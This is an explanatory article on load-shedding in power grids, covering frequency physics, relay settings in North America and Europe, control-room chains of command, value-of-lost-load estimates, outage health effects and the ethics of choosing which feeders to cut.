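# Leaving Load-Shedding Decisions to Human Operators in Automated Power Grids

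## How load-shedding works and who orders it

Load-shedding is the deliberate disconnection of some electricity customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Grid companies (the organisations that run transmission and distribution networks, or coordinate the grid of a whole region) resort to it when generation cannot meet demand, or when a line is about to carry more power than it can handle. Relays, which are automatic switching devices with settings fixed in advance, disconnect some customers in well under a second. Operators, the people on shift in control rooms, order the remaining disconnections over minutes or hours. Control rooms are now starting to use machine-learning tools as well, and grid companies and regulators will have to settle which of the operators' decisions to hand to software and which to leave to people. The answer depends largely on how much time there is to decide,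 which is mostly determined by physics.

### Balance, frequency and voltage

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators have to supply whatever customers draw at the moment they draw it. Any shortfall takes energy from the heavy rotors spinning in power stations and slows them down. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current (normally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America), so the frequency drops too. EirGrid, Ireland's transmission company, describes the usual case in its *RoCoF Alternative Solutions Project Phase 2 Report*. A large generator suddenly disconnects, supply falls below demand, and frequency falls until the company restores the balance in the seconds and minutes that follow.

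Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a low reading shows that power is short but not where. Voltage varies by location. It sags where lines carry heavy loads over long distances, or where nearby equipment supplies too little reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains electric and magnetic fields but does no net work. Voltage can therefore collapse in one district while frequency remains normal. Energy Community law, which extends EU energy rules to neighbouring countries, distinguishes low-frequency disconnection, which is meant to restore the balance between demand and generation, from low-voltage disconnection, which is meant to restore voltage.

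How fast frequency falls after a sudden loss follows from a short formula:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0 \, \Delta P}{2 H S}$$

Here $f$ is frequency, $t$ is time in seconds and $f_0$ is the normal frequency. $\Delta P$ is generation minus demand, which is negative after a loss of generation. $S$ is the combined rating of the connected generators (strictly in volt-amperes, though gigawatts will do for a rough estimate). $H$, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds the generators could deliver their full rated output from the motion of their rotors alone.

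The formula comes from the energy in the rotors. *Definition and Formulation of Inertia Service Incorporating Inverter-Based Resources* (2026) states that a generator's kinetic energy is $\frac{1}{2}J\omega^2$, where $J$ is the rotor's moment of inertia and $\omega$ is its angular speed, and that this equals $H$ times the generator's rating at normal speed. Power is the rate at which energy changes, so the missing power determines how much speed the rotors lose each second. The factor of 2 comes from differentiating $\omega^2$.

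A 30 GW system running at 50 Hz with $H$ = 4 seconds holds 4 × 30 = 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy in its rotors. If it loses 1.5 GW of generation, frequency falls at 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.31 Hz a second. Great Britain's relays start disconnecting customers at 48.8 Hz, 1.2 Hz below normal, which this system would reach in 3.8 seconds if nothing responded.

Normally, both demand and generation respond when frequency drops. *A Corrective Frequency-Constrained Unit Commitment with Data-driven Estimation of Optimal UFLS* (2025), a paper on under-frequency load-shedding (UFLS) in island grids, uses a fuller equation with two more terms for these responses. The first is damping, which is the slight fall in demand as frequency drops. The second is the primary response, in which generators automatically raise their output as they slow. Together these allow a grid to withstand any loss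 up to a critical size without cutting anyone off, and ideally relays would shed only the excess above that size.

The worked figure is also somewhat pessimistic compared with real events. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, found that serious disturbances on the continent caused frequency to fall or rise by 0.5 to 1 Hz a second at an imbalance of 20 percent. At the example's 5 percent imbalance, the equivalent rate is 0.13 to 0.25 Hz a second, and frequency would take between five and ten seconds to fall to 48.8 Hz. An operator still could not read the alarms, estimate the shortfall, choose which customers to cut and send the commands in that time. The time available shrinks as conventional plant is displaced by solar farms and batteries, which connect through electronics and by default add no heavy rotor. With $H$ at 2 seconds, frequency in the example reaches 48.8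 Hz in 1.9 seconds.

### How one failure becomes many

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each lost line or generator overloads the next. Low frequency can start one because generators have their own protection, which disconnects them before abnormal speed damages them. Each disconnection worsens the power shortage that lowered the frequency. Load-shedding relays must therefore be set to act at a higher frequency than generator protection.

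Overloaded lines can also force load-shedding, even when there is enough generation. Power divides among the available paths according to their electrical properties, so when a line trips, its share moves at once onto the remaining lines. If one of those now carries more than its rating, it heats and sags, protective equipment disconnects it, and the power shifts again. To prepare for the next failure, operators use software that repeatedly simulates the loss of each important line or generator and flags whatever would overload afterwards. Some limits are more critical than others. In *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), MISO, the company that coordinates the grid across much of the central United States, describes one whose breach could lead to instability or cascading outages. Operators must correct any breach of that limit within 30 minutes.

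That half-hour is the time allowed to act before the next failure. Once a cascade has started, there is much less time. In the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected 24 seconds after the first of three large losses of generation, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Automatic load-shedding operated but could not stop the collapse, which excessive voltage was driving.

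### Disconnection by relay

An under-frequency relay in a substation measures the grid's frequency and opens a breaker when the frequency drops below a set level. The breaker often controls a single feeder, a local distribution line serving a group of customers. Companies stagger the settings so that a modest shortfall in generation disconnects only the first block of customers, while a severe one disconnects more blocks in turn.

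NERC, which oversees mandatory reliability standards in North America, publishes the settings for New York, New England, Ontario and the Maritime provinces of Canada in a regional standard, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*. The European figures come from the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), the EU's code for grid emergencies, which sets different values for each separately synchronised area.

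| | Northeastern North America (NERC) | Continental Europe (European Commission) | Great Britain (European Commission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal frequency | 60 Hz | 50 Hz | 50 Hz |
| First block trips at | 59.5 Hz | 49.0 Hz | 48.8 Hz |
| Size of first block | 6.5–7.5% of load | 5% of load | 5% of load |
| Last required fast block trips at | 58.9 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz |
| Total shed by then | 27.5–28.5% | 45% | 50% |
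| Number of steps | 4, plus a slow fifth | at least 6 | at least 4 |

The North American scheme starts much earlier. Its four fast blocks, at 59.5, 59.3, 59.1 and 58.9 Hz, have all been triggered by the time frequency is 1.8 percent below normal, whereas continental Europe's first block waits until 2 percent. Each fast block has 0.3 seconds to operate, including the time taken by the relay, any communication and the breaker. The fifth block, of 2 to 3 percent of load, also has its threshold at 59.5 Hz but takes ten seconds to trip. It is for cases where the earlier blocks have stopped the fall but left frequency too low, since the standard does not allow frequency to stay below 59.5 Hz for more than 30 seconds. In February 2025, NPCC, the regional council for the Northeast, had a team drafting a successor to this version of the standard (NPCC, 2025).

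Europe's code gives national companies more discretion. It sets the share of load to disconnect at the start and end of the scheme and interpolates linearly between them. At 48.5 Hz, the continental target is therefore 25 percent of load, plus or minus 7 percentage points. No single step on the continent may disconnect more than 10 percent of load. The code also requires companies to avoid adding any intentional delay to the operating time of relays and breakers.

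In the worked example, Great Britain's first block is 5 percent of 30 GW, or 1.5 GW, which happens to equal the shortfall. If the equipment takes 0.3 seconds to act, frequency falls another 0.09 Hz and then levels off. Reserves have to raise it back to 50 Hz.

In real events, the load shed rarely matches the planned blocks exactly. According to NERC's standard, its percentages refer to load at the yearly peak and only approximate what the relays would shed at any other hour. A feeder with many solar panels may also be exporting power at noon, and disconnecting it then would worsen the shortage. The European rules therefore count demand net of local generation, and they don't count a step that disconnects no net demand. Fixed blocks can also shed more load than the grid needs. The 2025 paper on island grids aims to correct this by estimating the right amount from how fast frequency initially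 falls.

Relays can also trigger falsely. When a substation that supplies many industrial motors loses power, the motors keep generating a voltage as they slow to a stop, which can trigger a relay as if the grid were short of power. NERC's remedy is an inhibit setting that blocks the relay when voltage is too low for a reliable reading.

The settings also divide load-shedding unevenly among companies. In the northeastern scheme, a company with a peak load of 100 MW or more sheds about 7 percent of its load at 59.5 Hz. A company with a peak between 25 and 50 MW sheds 28 to 50 percent in a single block at the same threshold, presumably because a small network has few feeders to divide. Its customers are therefore several times more likely to lose power in a mild disturbance.

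Under-voltage relays work on the same principle but measure voltage, and they disconnect demand in the area where voltage is failing. European transmission companies can combine them with a block on tap changers, the devices that adjust transformers to hold customers' voltage steady. That adjustment is normally useful, but during a voltage collapse it restores the demand that is pulling the transmission voltage down.

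### Schemes for a particular fault

Frequency and voltage relays respond to changes in frequency or voltage, whatever the cause. Engineers also build schemes that respond to one specific event. If studies show that losing a certain line at high load would overload its neighbour, the company can install equipment that detects the opening of that line and immediately trips a chosen set of feeders or generators. Such a scheme can act before frequency or voltage drifts, and it can relieve an overload that leaves both normal. It depends on the study behind it, because a fault that the engineers did not foresee will not trigger it.

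Under a related European Commission rule, companies may disconnect customers based only on how fast frequency is falling, while it is still above the first mandatory threshold. They may do this only when frequency is falling faster than it would after the largest loss the system was designed for. A company that adopts this method has 30 days to send its regulator a report explaining why.

### Manual load-shedding and rotating outages

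When the danger develops over minutes, operators can order the disconnection themselves. *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 3)*, from MRO, which monitors grid reliability in north-central North America, attributes these orders to two kinds of problems.

Operators may shed load locally when equipment is overloaded or would be if one more component failed. They cut a small amount of load to avoid losing a larger amount later. The customers they cut off lose power because of a failure that has not happened and may never happen. Because the overload is local, only cuts in certain places can relieve it, and sometimes the same district has to stay without power until conditions improve.

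During an area-wide shortage of generation, which usually comes with extreme weather, cutting demand almost anywhere in the area helps. Operators can rotate the outage by disconnecting one group of feeders for a set period, restoring it, and moving on to the next. When a company can see the shortage coming, it can plan these rotating outages and tell people about them in advance. But if it must shed a great deal of load very quickly and also protect hospitals and emergency services, it may have no feeders left to rotate.

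A shortage also comes with more warning than a transmission emergency. In a shortage, MISO issues advisories and graded public alerts, whereas a transmission emergency happens very quickly and without a public declaration. The disconnection around New Orleans in May 2025 was a transmission emergency.

Under contracted demand reduction, some customers, typically large industrial ones, accept a cheaper tariff or a payment in return for cutting their use when the grid company asks. Load-shedding in the strict sense is different because it disconnects firm load, meaning customers who have made no such agreement. If frequency is falling slowly enough, the European code requires companies to call on demand response and switch charging storage to generation before the relays disconnect anyone. But contracts often require notice, so a sudden emergency can leave customers who agreed to cuts connected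 while firm customers lose power.

### The chain of command

A manual order in North America usually starts with the regional coordinator, a grid company such as MISO that monitors a wider area than any single network owner. MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)* describes the steps. The coordinator uses real-time models to calculate how many megawatts to shed. In an area-wide shortage, it divides the total among its member companies by percentages agreed beforehand. Each company receives its share as a formal instruction and repeats it back, so that a misheard number does not cause a blackout in the wrong place. Each company then reports how much it has shed, and the coordinator checks whether the total is enough. Operators at the member companies can also shed load on their own initiative in a local emergency.

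The coordinator sends the order to shed load to a transmission control room. The transmission company must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, according to the *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) from Entergy, whose companies supply much of Louisiana. Entergy's transmission control room calls the company's office that handles interruptible customers if there is time, and relays the order word for word to the distribution control room.

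When operators in the distribution room are ordered to shed a number of megawatts, they work out which streets will lose power. They use a software tool that lists every feeder's ranking by importance to public safety, sheds the lower-ranked feeders first and rotates the outages among them. They can also pick feeders by hand. If this is too slow, the transmission room can take over and open breakers on its own lines, as Entergy's did around New Orleans. This sheds load in large blocks, because everything downstream of an opened breaker loses power at once, whatever its ranking.

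Europe's rules divide the work similarly. The transmission company sets the amount of net demand to disconnect and notifies the distribution companies, which must disconnect it without undue delay. The transmission company must then explain to its regulator, within 30 days, what it did and why.

### Four decisions inside one order

Shedding load involves four decisions: how much to shed, where, which customers to cut off, and when to restore power. Different people can make these decisions at different times, and they require different kinds of judgement.

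The size of the shortfall or overload largely determines how much load to shed, so the decision is almost entirely an engineering one. A relay scheme sets the amount in advance as a fixed percentage. Some judgement remains when the danger is a possible next failure, because somebody has to decide how likely that failure must be to justify an outage now.

Where to shed load depends on the kind of emergency. In a general shortage, location hardly matters, and each company can shed an agreed percentage. When a line is overloaded, shedding a megawatt may give full relief, give none, or even add to the overload, depending on the suburb. Software can calculate the best combination of place and amount, but on a large grid the calculation may take longer than the cascade. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Machine Learning for Scalable and Optimal Load Shedding Under Power System Contingency*, avoid this delay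 by training a neural network offline for each load centre. Each network then sets its centre's share of the shedding from local measurements. They tested the method on two simulated grids, the larger of which was a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 nodes.

Operators can often relieve the grid by cutting any of several feeders, and physics mostly doesn't determine which to choose. Cutting either of two 5 MW feeders on the same substation may have the same effect on the grid, even if one supplies a shopping centre and the other a block of flats where people depend on medical equipment at home. For automatic load-shedding, the companies made this choice when they decided which feeders would have relays and at what setting. In manual load-shedding, a ranking narrows the options, and an operator or a rotation tool chooses among them on the day.

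When to restore power is at first a technical question, because reconnecting too much demand at once can bring the emergency back. Entergy therefore waited for MISO's permission before restoring its customers. In Europe, the transmission company sets how much demand may return after consulting the distribution companies. Within that amount, it is mostly the distribution control room that decides which districts to reconnect first and which must wait longer, which is again a choice between customers.

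## What makes a grid decision ethically or economically sensitive

A grid decision is sensitive when it imposes serious or unequal losses on people and technical criteria alone do not settle it, as when operators choose which of two districts gets its power back first. Most control-room decisions, such as adjusting generators, changing voltages and approving maintenance, give people outside the room little reason to object. Six features help to identify the sensitive ones.

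The most obvious factor is the severity of the harm. Stopping a dialysis machine is worse than stopping a cinema projector. Whether the harm lasts after power returns is a separate factor. A cinema can show its film the next day, but a clinic must replace spoiled vaccines, even if they were cheap.

It also matters who loses power. A feeder serves particular streets, so anyone with a network map can tell who will be cut off when its breaker opens. If the same feeder is disconnected every time, the people on it carry an unequal burden and could reasonably ask why. A factory that agreed to interruptions in its contract has much less reason to complain than firm customers, who made no such agreement and usually have no other network to switch to.

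Some decisions involve a conflict between values that engineering cannot rank. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) points out that a shedding plan can be physically optimal and still concentrate interruptions unfairly in particular regions. It proposes measuring this with a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Researchers can build fairness into the software, but somebody has to set the parameters. In *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (2024), a parameter λ sets how heavily the program weighs the total load shed, and a parameter γ limits how disproportionate any one location's share can be. A smaller γ spreads the outage more evenly, but measurements of the grid cannot determine the right value.

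Finally, a decision can move a lot of money from one group to another without cutting anyone's power, for instance by paying one generator to run and another to stop.

A decision can be sensitive without having all six features, but it must involve some conflict of values. If engineering alone determines the answer, there are no competing values to weigh, however high the stakes. The other five features affect how much it matters who weighs those values.

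### Uncertain, dangerous and regulated decisions

Sensitivity is different from uncertainty, though the two are easy to confuse. An operator who doesn't know whether tonight's wind will supply 800 MW or 1,200 MW may keep extra gas plant running in case. The uncertainty is large, but a wrong guess mostly wastes fuel, and a better forecast would shrink the problem. When cutting either of two feeders would relieve the grid equally, the operator can know both loads to the kilowatt and still not know which to cut. More data about the grid won't help. Software that referred decisions to a person only when its own confidence was low would never refer this one.

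A safety-critical decision, one where a failure can injure or kill, is not always a sensitive one. A relay that disconnects a fallen power line in a fraction of a second is about as safety-critical as anything on the grid, but nobody wants a person to deliberate first, because nobody has a reasonable interest in the line staying live. Restoring one district before another on a mild afternoon may endanger no one, but it becomes sensitive if the district that waits also waited longest after each of the last five outages.

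Legal categories divide these decisions differently. The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. A learned model that shuts down overheating equipment could fall into that class, even though nobody disputes what it should do. A rotation list that an engineer typed into a spreadsheet may determine which streets lose power, but the Act doesn't cover it because it isn't AI.

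### Putting a price on an outage

Economists try to make the losses comparable by estimating the value of lost load, which is what an interruption costs the people who lose power, divided by the energy they would have used:

$$\text{value of lost load} = \frac{\text{cost of the outage to customers}}{\text{energy not supplied}}$$

The Alaska Center for Energy and Power's *Value of Lost Load (VOLL)* defines the cost of an outage as either what customers would pay to avoid it or what they would accept as compensation for enduring it. The two amounts can differ a lot because income limits what people can pay but not what they might ask for.

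The *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), which the consultancy Brattle wrote for ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes four ways to estimate the cost of an outage. In a stated-preference survey, researchers describe imaginary outages and ask customers what avoiding them would be worth. Surveys can cover every kind of customer and outage, but people may not do what they say they would. Researchers can also use market data, such as purchases of backup generators, to estimate roughly what households will spend to avoid outages. These data are of little use where outages are rare, because a generator may not be worth buying there.

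Macroeconomic models instead divide the output of a region or industry by the electricity it uses. If an industry adds $10 billion of value a year using 2 million MWh, each MWh supports $5,000 of output. Brattle warns that for businesses, these estimates may be too low in the short run and too high in the long run, as businesses improve their energy efficiency. Researchers can also survey customers about their costs after a real outage.

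Nearly 3,000 households and about 1,700 businesses completed Brattle's survey in Texas. Brattle asked households whether they would pay a hypothetical company a one-time fee for backup power during a single outage. It then offered a higher fee to those who had accepted a low one, and a lower fee to those who had refused a high one. Using a statistical model of the answers, Brattle estimated that the average household would pay $7.03 to avoid a one-hour outage, $11.72 to avoid a two-hour outage, and $1.38 more for each further hour up to 16. The average home uses about 1.8 kWh in an hour, so $7.03 for one hour is equivalent to nearly $4,000 per MWh. Brattle asked businesses directly what the outage would most likely cost them in total.

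*ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) used the same two kinds of question in surveys covering 30 US service territories. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* also relies on a stated-preference survey.

| Value per MWh | Homes | Businesses | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, two-hour outage (Brattle) | $3,303 | $407,229 (small); $12,783 (medium and large) | $21,326 |
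| 30 US service territories, two-hour outage (Larsen and colleagues) | $5,030 | $100,000 | – |
| Great Britain, headline figure (NERA) | – | – | £23,271 |

Homes come out lowest in both American surveys, but the gap ranges from about 4 to 1 for larger Texas businesses to more than 120 to 1 for small ones. Brattle attributes the small-business figure mainly to how little electricity these customers use, which turns a moderate loss per outage into a very high loss per missing MWh. Losses also vary among businesses. In the survey by Larsen and colleagues, the average business lost $3,571 in a two-hour outage, yet 21 percent reported losing nothing.

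Even the overall figure for Texas is imprecise. For a one-hour outage it is $35,685, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly $25,000 to $53,000. It rises to $61,394 without the large customers connected directly to the transmission network, whom Texas companies generally don't shed.

Dividing by energy can even reverse a ranking. NERA found that British customers care more about avoiding a power cut in winter than in summer, but they also use more electricity in winter, so the value per MWh is lower then. The same thing happens between households. Holding everything else at average levels, Larsen and colleagues put the cost of a 24-hour outage at $49.17 for a home near the bottom of the range of annual use (1,693 kWh) and $62.60 for one near the top (28,707 kWh). Divided by an average day's consumption, that is roughly $10,600 per MWh for the small user and $800 for the large one.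 A company that worked from these figures would cut off the large users first. The table uses a single average for all homes, so it doesn't show this difference.

Duration causes a similar problem. The first hour without power costs a Texas household $7.03, and later hours add much less. One-hour outages at four homes therefore cost $28.12 in total, while a four-hour outage at one home costs $14.48. Taken at face value, these figures favor leaving the same people without power over rotating outages.

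The later hours of an outage may cost more than they appear to. RMI's *Power Outages Cost More Than We Account For* notes that some losses, such as spoiled food, typically grow after a critical window of perhaps four to eight hours. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025) starts from the value of lost load, then covers ten cost factors for households because that figure omits harms that only long outages cause.

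### Deaths and illness

The Iberian blackout of April 2025 lasted about ten hours, and officials reported eight deaths. Four of the deaths involved makeshift sources of light, heat or power, which can cause fires and carbon monoxide poisoning. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for deaths that nobody had attributed to the blackout. They trained statistical models on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, then compared the actual number of deaths that week with the number the models predicted had the power stayed on.

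In Spain, 167 more people died than expected on the day of the blackout and the two days after it (95 percent credible interval 28 to 300). Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of them. Portugal had no clear excess, and neither did Spain over the full week. Perhaps the blackout hastened the deaths of very frail people by a few days, though ordinary variation over a week could also hide a real effect. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, but their interval ran from −35 to 330. The blackout probably killed many more people than the official count, but how many more is quite uncertain.

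Some older blackouts appear to have been deadlier. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research linking the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States to a 25 percent rise in non-accidental deaths, and suggest that mild spring weather kept Spain's figure down. The harm also depends on what else fails. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* reports higher mortality in nursing homes that lost both power and water in the 2021 Texas storm, but no significant difference in those that lost power alone.

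Smaller outages are associated with more hospital admissions. McBrien, Mork and colleagues (2026), in *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, studied more than 23 million older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, in 2018. They compared days when at least 1 percent of a county's customers had no power for eight hours or more with the same weekday in the same county and month. Emergency admissions for heart and circulatory disease were 2.0 percent higher the day after an outage, and respiratory admissions were 2.5 percent higher on the same day. These averages probably understate the effect on people who lost power, since up to 99 percent of the county's customers may have kept it. When an outage affected at least 5 percent of customers, same-day respiratory admissions were 6.7 percent higher.

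Most load-shedding lasts well under eight hours, so the results on duration matter more here. McBrien and colleagues found no safe threshold. Admissions rose linearly, by about 0.1 percent for each additional hour without power, and they conclude that even one-hour outages can do harm. The estimate for short outages depends partly on the model's fit, and the data did not separate planned outages from unplanned ones. A two-hour rotating outage with a warning is presumably less dangerous than an overnight blackout caused by a storm. Still, a grid company cannot assume that any outage is short enough to be harmless. The association with heart admissions was also stronger on unusually hot days, when air conditioning makes a power shortage more likely.

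Power cuts are a more direct danger to people on home ventilators. In interviews for *Health System Factors Affecting the Experience of Non-Invasive Ventilation Provision*, New Zealanders with neuromuscular disorders said they feared suffocating in a power cut because they could not take off their masks by themselves. Some had a backup battery from their hospital, but others had to buy their own, which one patient said cost $700.

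*Home mechanical ventilation*, a clinical review, lists an external battery as something a patient needs, and many batteries for medical equipment last eight hours. A patient with a charged battery should get through a two-hour cut. But the grid company probably doesn't know who has a battery, and may not know who has a ventilator. In *Reducing health inequalities in disasters*, a British survey, only 31.6 percent of respondents who relied on electrical medical equipment at home were on a priority services register, a list of customers who may need extra help from their energy company.

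### Two feeders

Suppose an operator has to shed 10 MW for two hours and can cut either of two feeders. One supplies shops and offices, with an illustrative value of lost load of $30,000 per MWh, and the other supplies homes, at $5,000 per MWh. Either cut withholds 10 × 2 = 20 MWh, so cutting the commercial feeder costs 20 × $30,000 = $600,000 and cutting the residential one costs 20 × $5,000 = $100,000.

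Software that minimises total cost will cut power to the homes. It will do so every time, because the calculation doesn't track who has already lost power. Using the American figures in the table instead of the illustrative values changes the totals but not the order. At 1.8 kW per home, the residential feeder supplies roughly 5,600 households, so the $100,000 comes to about $18 per household.

If a few of the residents are on home ventilators, the estimated residential cost hardly changes. Larsen and colleagues put the cost of a 24-hour outage at $61.09 for a household with a high-risk health condition and $53.78 for one without, a difference of 14 percent. Even if every home on the feeder had such a condition, the residential cost would rise only to $114,000. This comparison is rough because the category ranges from refrigerated medicine to supplemental oxygen, and Brattle found a wider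 gap for short outages than for long ones.

The survey method also measures extreme values poorly. Brattle capped its high fee at about 50 percent above what it expected a home with that level of use to pay. A parent who would give up everything to keep a child's ventilator running could only answer yes to that fee.

### For and against minimising cost

Economists have a reasonable reply to the charge that counting costs is callous. Somebody loses power whichever breaker opens, and an operator who refuses to count costs still makes the choice without knowing what it will cost. Cutting the commercial feeder causes an extra $500,000 in losses, including wages and goods that people needed. The actual difference may be larger because, as RMI notes, the value of lost load excludes supply-chain losses at businesses outside the outage zone.

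The saving could also pay for compensation. If the businesses gave each of the 5,600 households $50, more than the $18 each lost, they would spend $280,000 to avoid losing $600,000. The method can also account for the risk to patients. If preventing a death is worth an illustrative $10 million, a 5 percent chance that the outage kills someone adds $500,000 to the cost of cutting power to the homes, which makes cutting either feeder cost about the same.

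ERCOT commissioned the Texas figures for planning, such as setting a reliability standard, not for choosing which streets lose power. An average over all customers does much less harm in planning, because everyone on the grid shares the benefit of extra capacity.

The compensation argument works only if somebody makes the payment; otherwise, the households are worse off. The prices also depend partly on wealth. Larsen and colleagues put the cost of a 24-hour outage at $49.31 for households earning under $50,000 a year and $63.77 for those earning over $150,000. Brattle's review of earlier research suggests that a low willingness to pay may reflect a low ability to pay. An economist can correct for this by giving poorer households' dollars more weight, but choosing the weights is another value judgement.

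However, an income gap of 29 percent cannot explain why homes rank so far below businesses. A bigger problem is that the surveys ask households what they would pay to avoid an outage, but ask businesses what they would lose in one. Larsen and colleagues have a good reason for this, since much of what a household suffers in a short outage is inconvenience rather than financial loss. But minimising cost then means comparing an amount limited by a family's budget with one that has no such limit. It is hard to say how much of the gap between homes and businesses comes from the wording of the questions.

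People who think in terms of rights object that some losses do not belong in the cost calculation. On this view, a patient's right not to be put in mortal danger rules out certain options, and the company may minimise cost only among the rest. Many economists would accept that constraint. But it protects only the patients the company knows about, and the low registration rate in Britain suggests that many would be missed. It also gives no guidance when cutting off either feeder would endanger a patient.

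Adding up small losses raises a different difficulty. The $600,000 might consist of a thousand businesses losing $600 each, and it is not obvious that any number of such losses outweighs a death. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that fallen equipment has pinned a worker in a television transmitter room and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon argues that they should do it at once, however many people are watching.

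On the other hand, societies routinely accept small risks of death for modest conveniences, as when they set speed limits. Cutting the residential feeder could resemble either case. If the operator knows that a particular patient has no battery, that patient is in much the same position as Jones. If the operator knows only that someone among 5,600 households may face a slight risk, the speed limit is the better comparison. The same cut can therefore become more sensitive when the company learns more about who lives on the feeder.

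### Four hard cases

Curtailing a wind farm means ordering it to produce less than the wind allows, usually because the lines cannot carry its full output. No customer loses power, but the farm's owner loses revenue. The owner of a 100 MW farm that gives up five hours of full output at $60 per MWh loses $30,000, and the sensitive question is whether customers should cover that loss through their bills. The sum here is small, but repeated curtailment on a congested grid can make it very large. Once a contract or market rule fixes the order of curtailment and who pays, the operator's instruction is close to routine. Without a rule that ranks the farms, the decision is sensitive if several of them could relieve the lines equally well and one owner keeps taking the loss.

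Lowering voltage slightly is gentler still. A simple electric heater draws power in proportion to the square of the voltage, so a 3 percent reduction cuts its demand by about 6 percent (0.97² = 0.94). Other devices respond less, and a heater with a thermostat eventually makes up the difference by running longer. The reduction is spread across all customers, hardly anyone notices it, and the operator can undo it within minutes. Customers at the far end of a long feeder may be an exception, because they already have the lowest voltage and their equipment may stop working properly if it falls further. As long as voltage stays within its permitted range everywhere, the decision raises very little ethical or economic concern.

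An operator who calls on an interruptible contract may cost a factory a day's production. The order is still less sensitive than a cut to firm customers who would lose much less, because the factory's owner agreed to the risk and was paid for it. That consent goes no further than the contract, and it doesn't cover workers who are sent home without pay. If the contract is vague, an owner who expected one interruption a year can reasonably complain when the operator orders a twentieth in August.

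In the hardest of the four cases, an operator opens a breaker so that a crew can repair one of the two lines supplying a town. Nobody loses power or money when the breaker opens, and the operator can close it again that evening. Judged by its immediate effects, the action meets none of the six criteria. But the town depends on one line for eight hours. If that line fails twice a year on average, the chance that it fails during the repair is 2 × 8 / 8,760, or about 0.2 percent.

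Even if that risk is acceptable, the repair also leaves the operator with fewer choices later. If the afternoon turns hot and the remaining line approaches its limit, the operator has to cut load from the town's few feeders and may be unable to spare the one that supplies the nursing home. With both lines in service, the operator might not have needed to cut anyone. The switching action is sensitive because it affects these later choices. Whoever scheduled the repair for July when October was possible partly decided whether the nursing home would lose power, probably without realizing it.

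Planning standards are unlikely to account for this. A review for National Grid, a British network company, found that existing standards base their thresholds only on a customer group's estimated peak demand, and assume that all customers value avoiding an interruption roughly equally. The standards therefore treat a town with three nursing homes the same as a town full of warehouses if their peak demand is equal.

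## Who is cut off first: priority lists, fairness and data centres

Operators who have to disconnect feeders usually work from a list that other people drew up months earlier. Engineers at the grid company write most of it, under rules from a regulator and sometimes from a legislature. Arguments about who should lose power first are therefore mostly about the list and who has the authority to write it.

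### How a feeder gets its rank

Entergy reclassifies every distribution feeder once a year by how critical its customers are to public safety. In a shortage, it cuts off interruptible customers first if there is time, then the lowest-ranked feeders in rotation, and critical customers such as hospitals and water works last. Staff rehearse the whole procedure twice a year, for storm damage in spring and winter weather in autumn.

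After a winter storm forced load-shedding across the region in February 2021, Entergy also regrouped its feeders to match load pockets, which are areas that depend on limited transmission. A network-wide ranking is of little use when only one pocket is overloaded.

A feeder is an awkward unit for ranking people. Suppose a hospital uses 3 MW of a 10 MW feeder. Protecting the hospital also protects 7 MW of ordinary homes and shops, whose owners keep their power because of their address. A patient on a home ventilator two streets away may be on an unprotected feeder. Every protected feeder also leaves fewer to share the outage. If a company has to shed a share $s$ of its load, and a share $r$ of the load is available for rotation, then each feeder in the rotation is off for this fraction of the time:

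$$\text{fraction of time off} = \frac{s}{r}$$

With a 10 percent shortage and 80 percent of the load in rotation, each feeder in rotation is off for an eighth of the time, or three hours a day. If the protected list grows until only 40 percent of the load remains in rotation, the same shortage leaves each of those feeders off for six hours a day. Once the shortage equals the share of load in rotation, every unprotected feeder is off continuously.

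Companies can build a separate feeder for a hospital, or install remotely controlled switches that split a feeder into sections. Smart meters with a built-in switch could in principle leave one house on while its neighbours are off. But a company would have to send thousands of commands instead of opening a single breaker, so this is more plausible for a shortage it expects than for an overload it must relieve in half an hour.

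Great Britain's published plan for long shortages, the government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code*, relies much less on ranking. The code sorts customers into 18 lettered blocks, each with roughly 5 percent of demand. A cut lasts three hours. If the country is short by one block's worth of power, electricity companies disconnect one block at a time, so each block loses power about three times a week, for about nine hours in all. In a deeper shortage, companies disconnect more blocks at once, and each block's turn comes sooner. Customers can look up their letter by postcode and find their turns on a timetable. Ministers, not operators, decide when to start the rota.

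A major hospital or similar site can apply for protection, but in general only if the company can isolate its supply from its neighbours'. A hospital on a feeder shared with other customers is therefore usually unprotected and has to rely on its own generators. Individual households cannot get protection, even if someone there depends on medical equipment. Those on the priority services register may get a warning or a visit, but their power can still be cut off.

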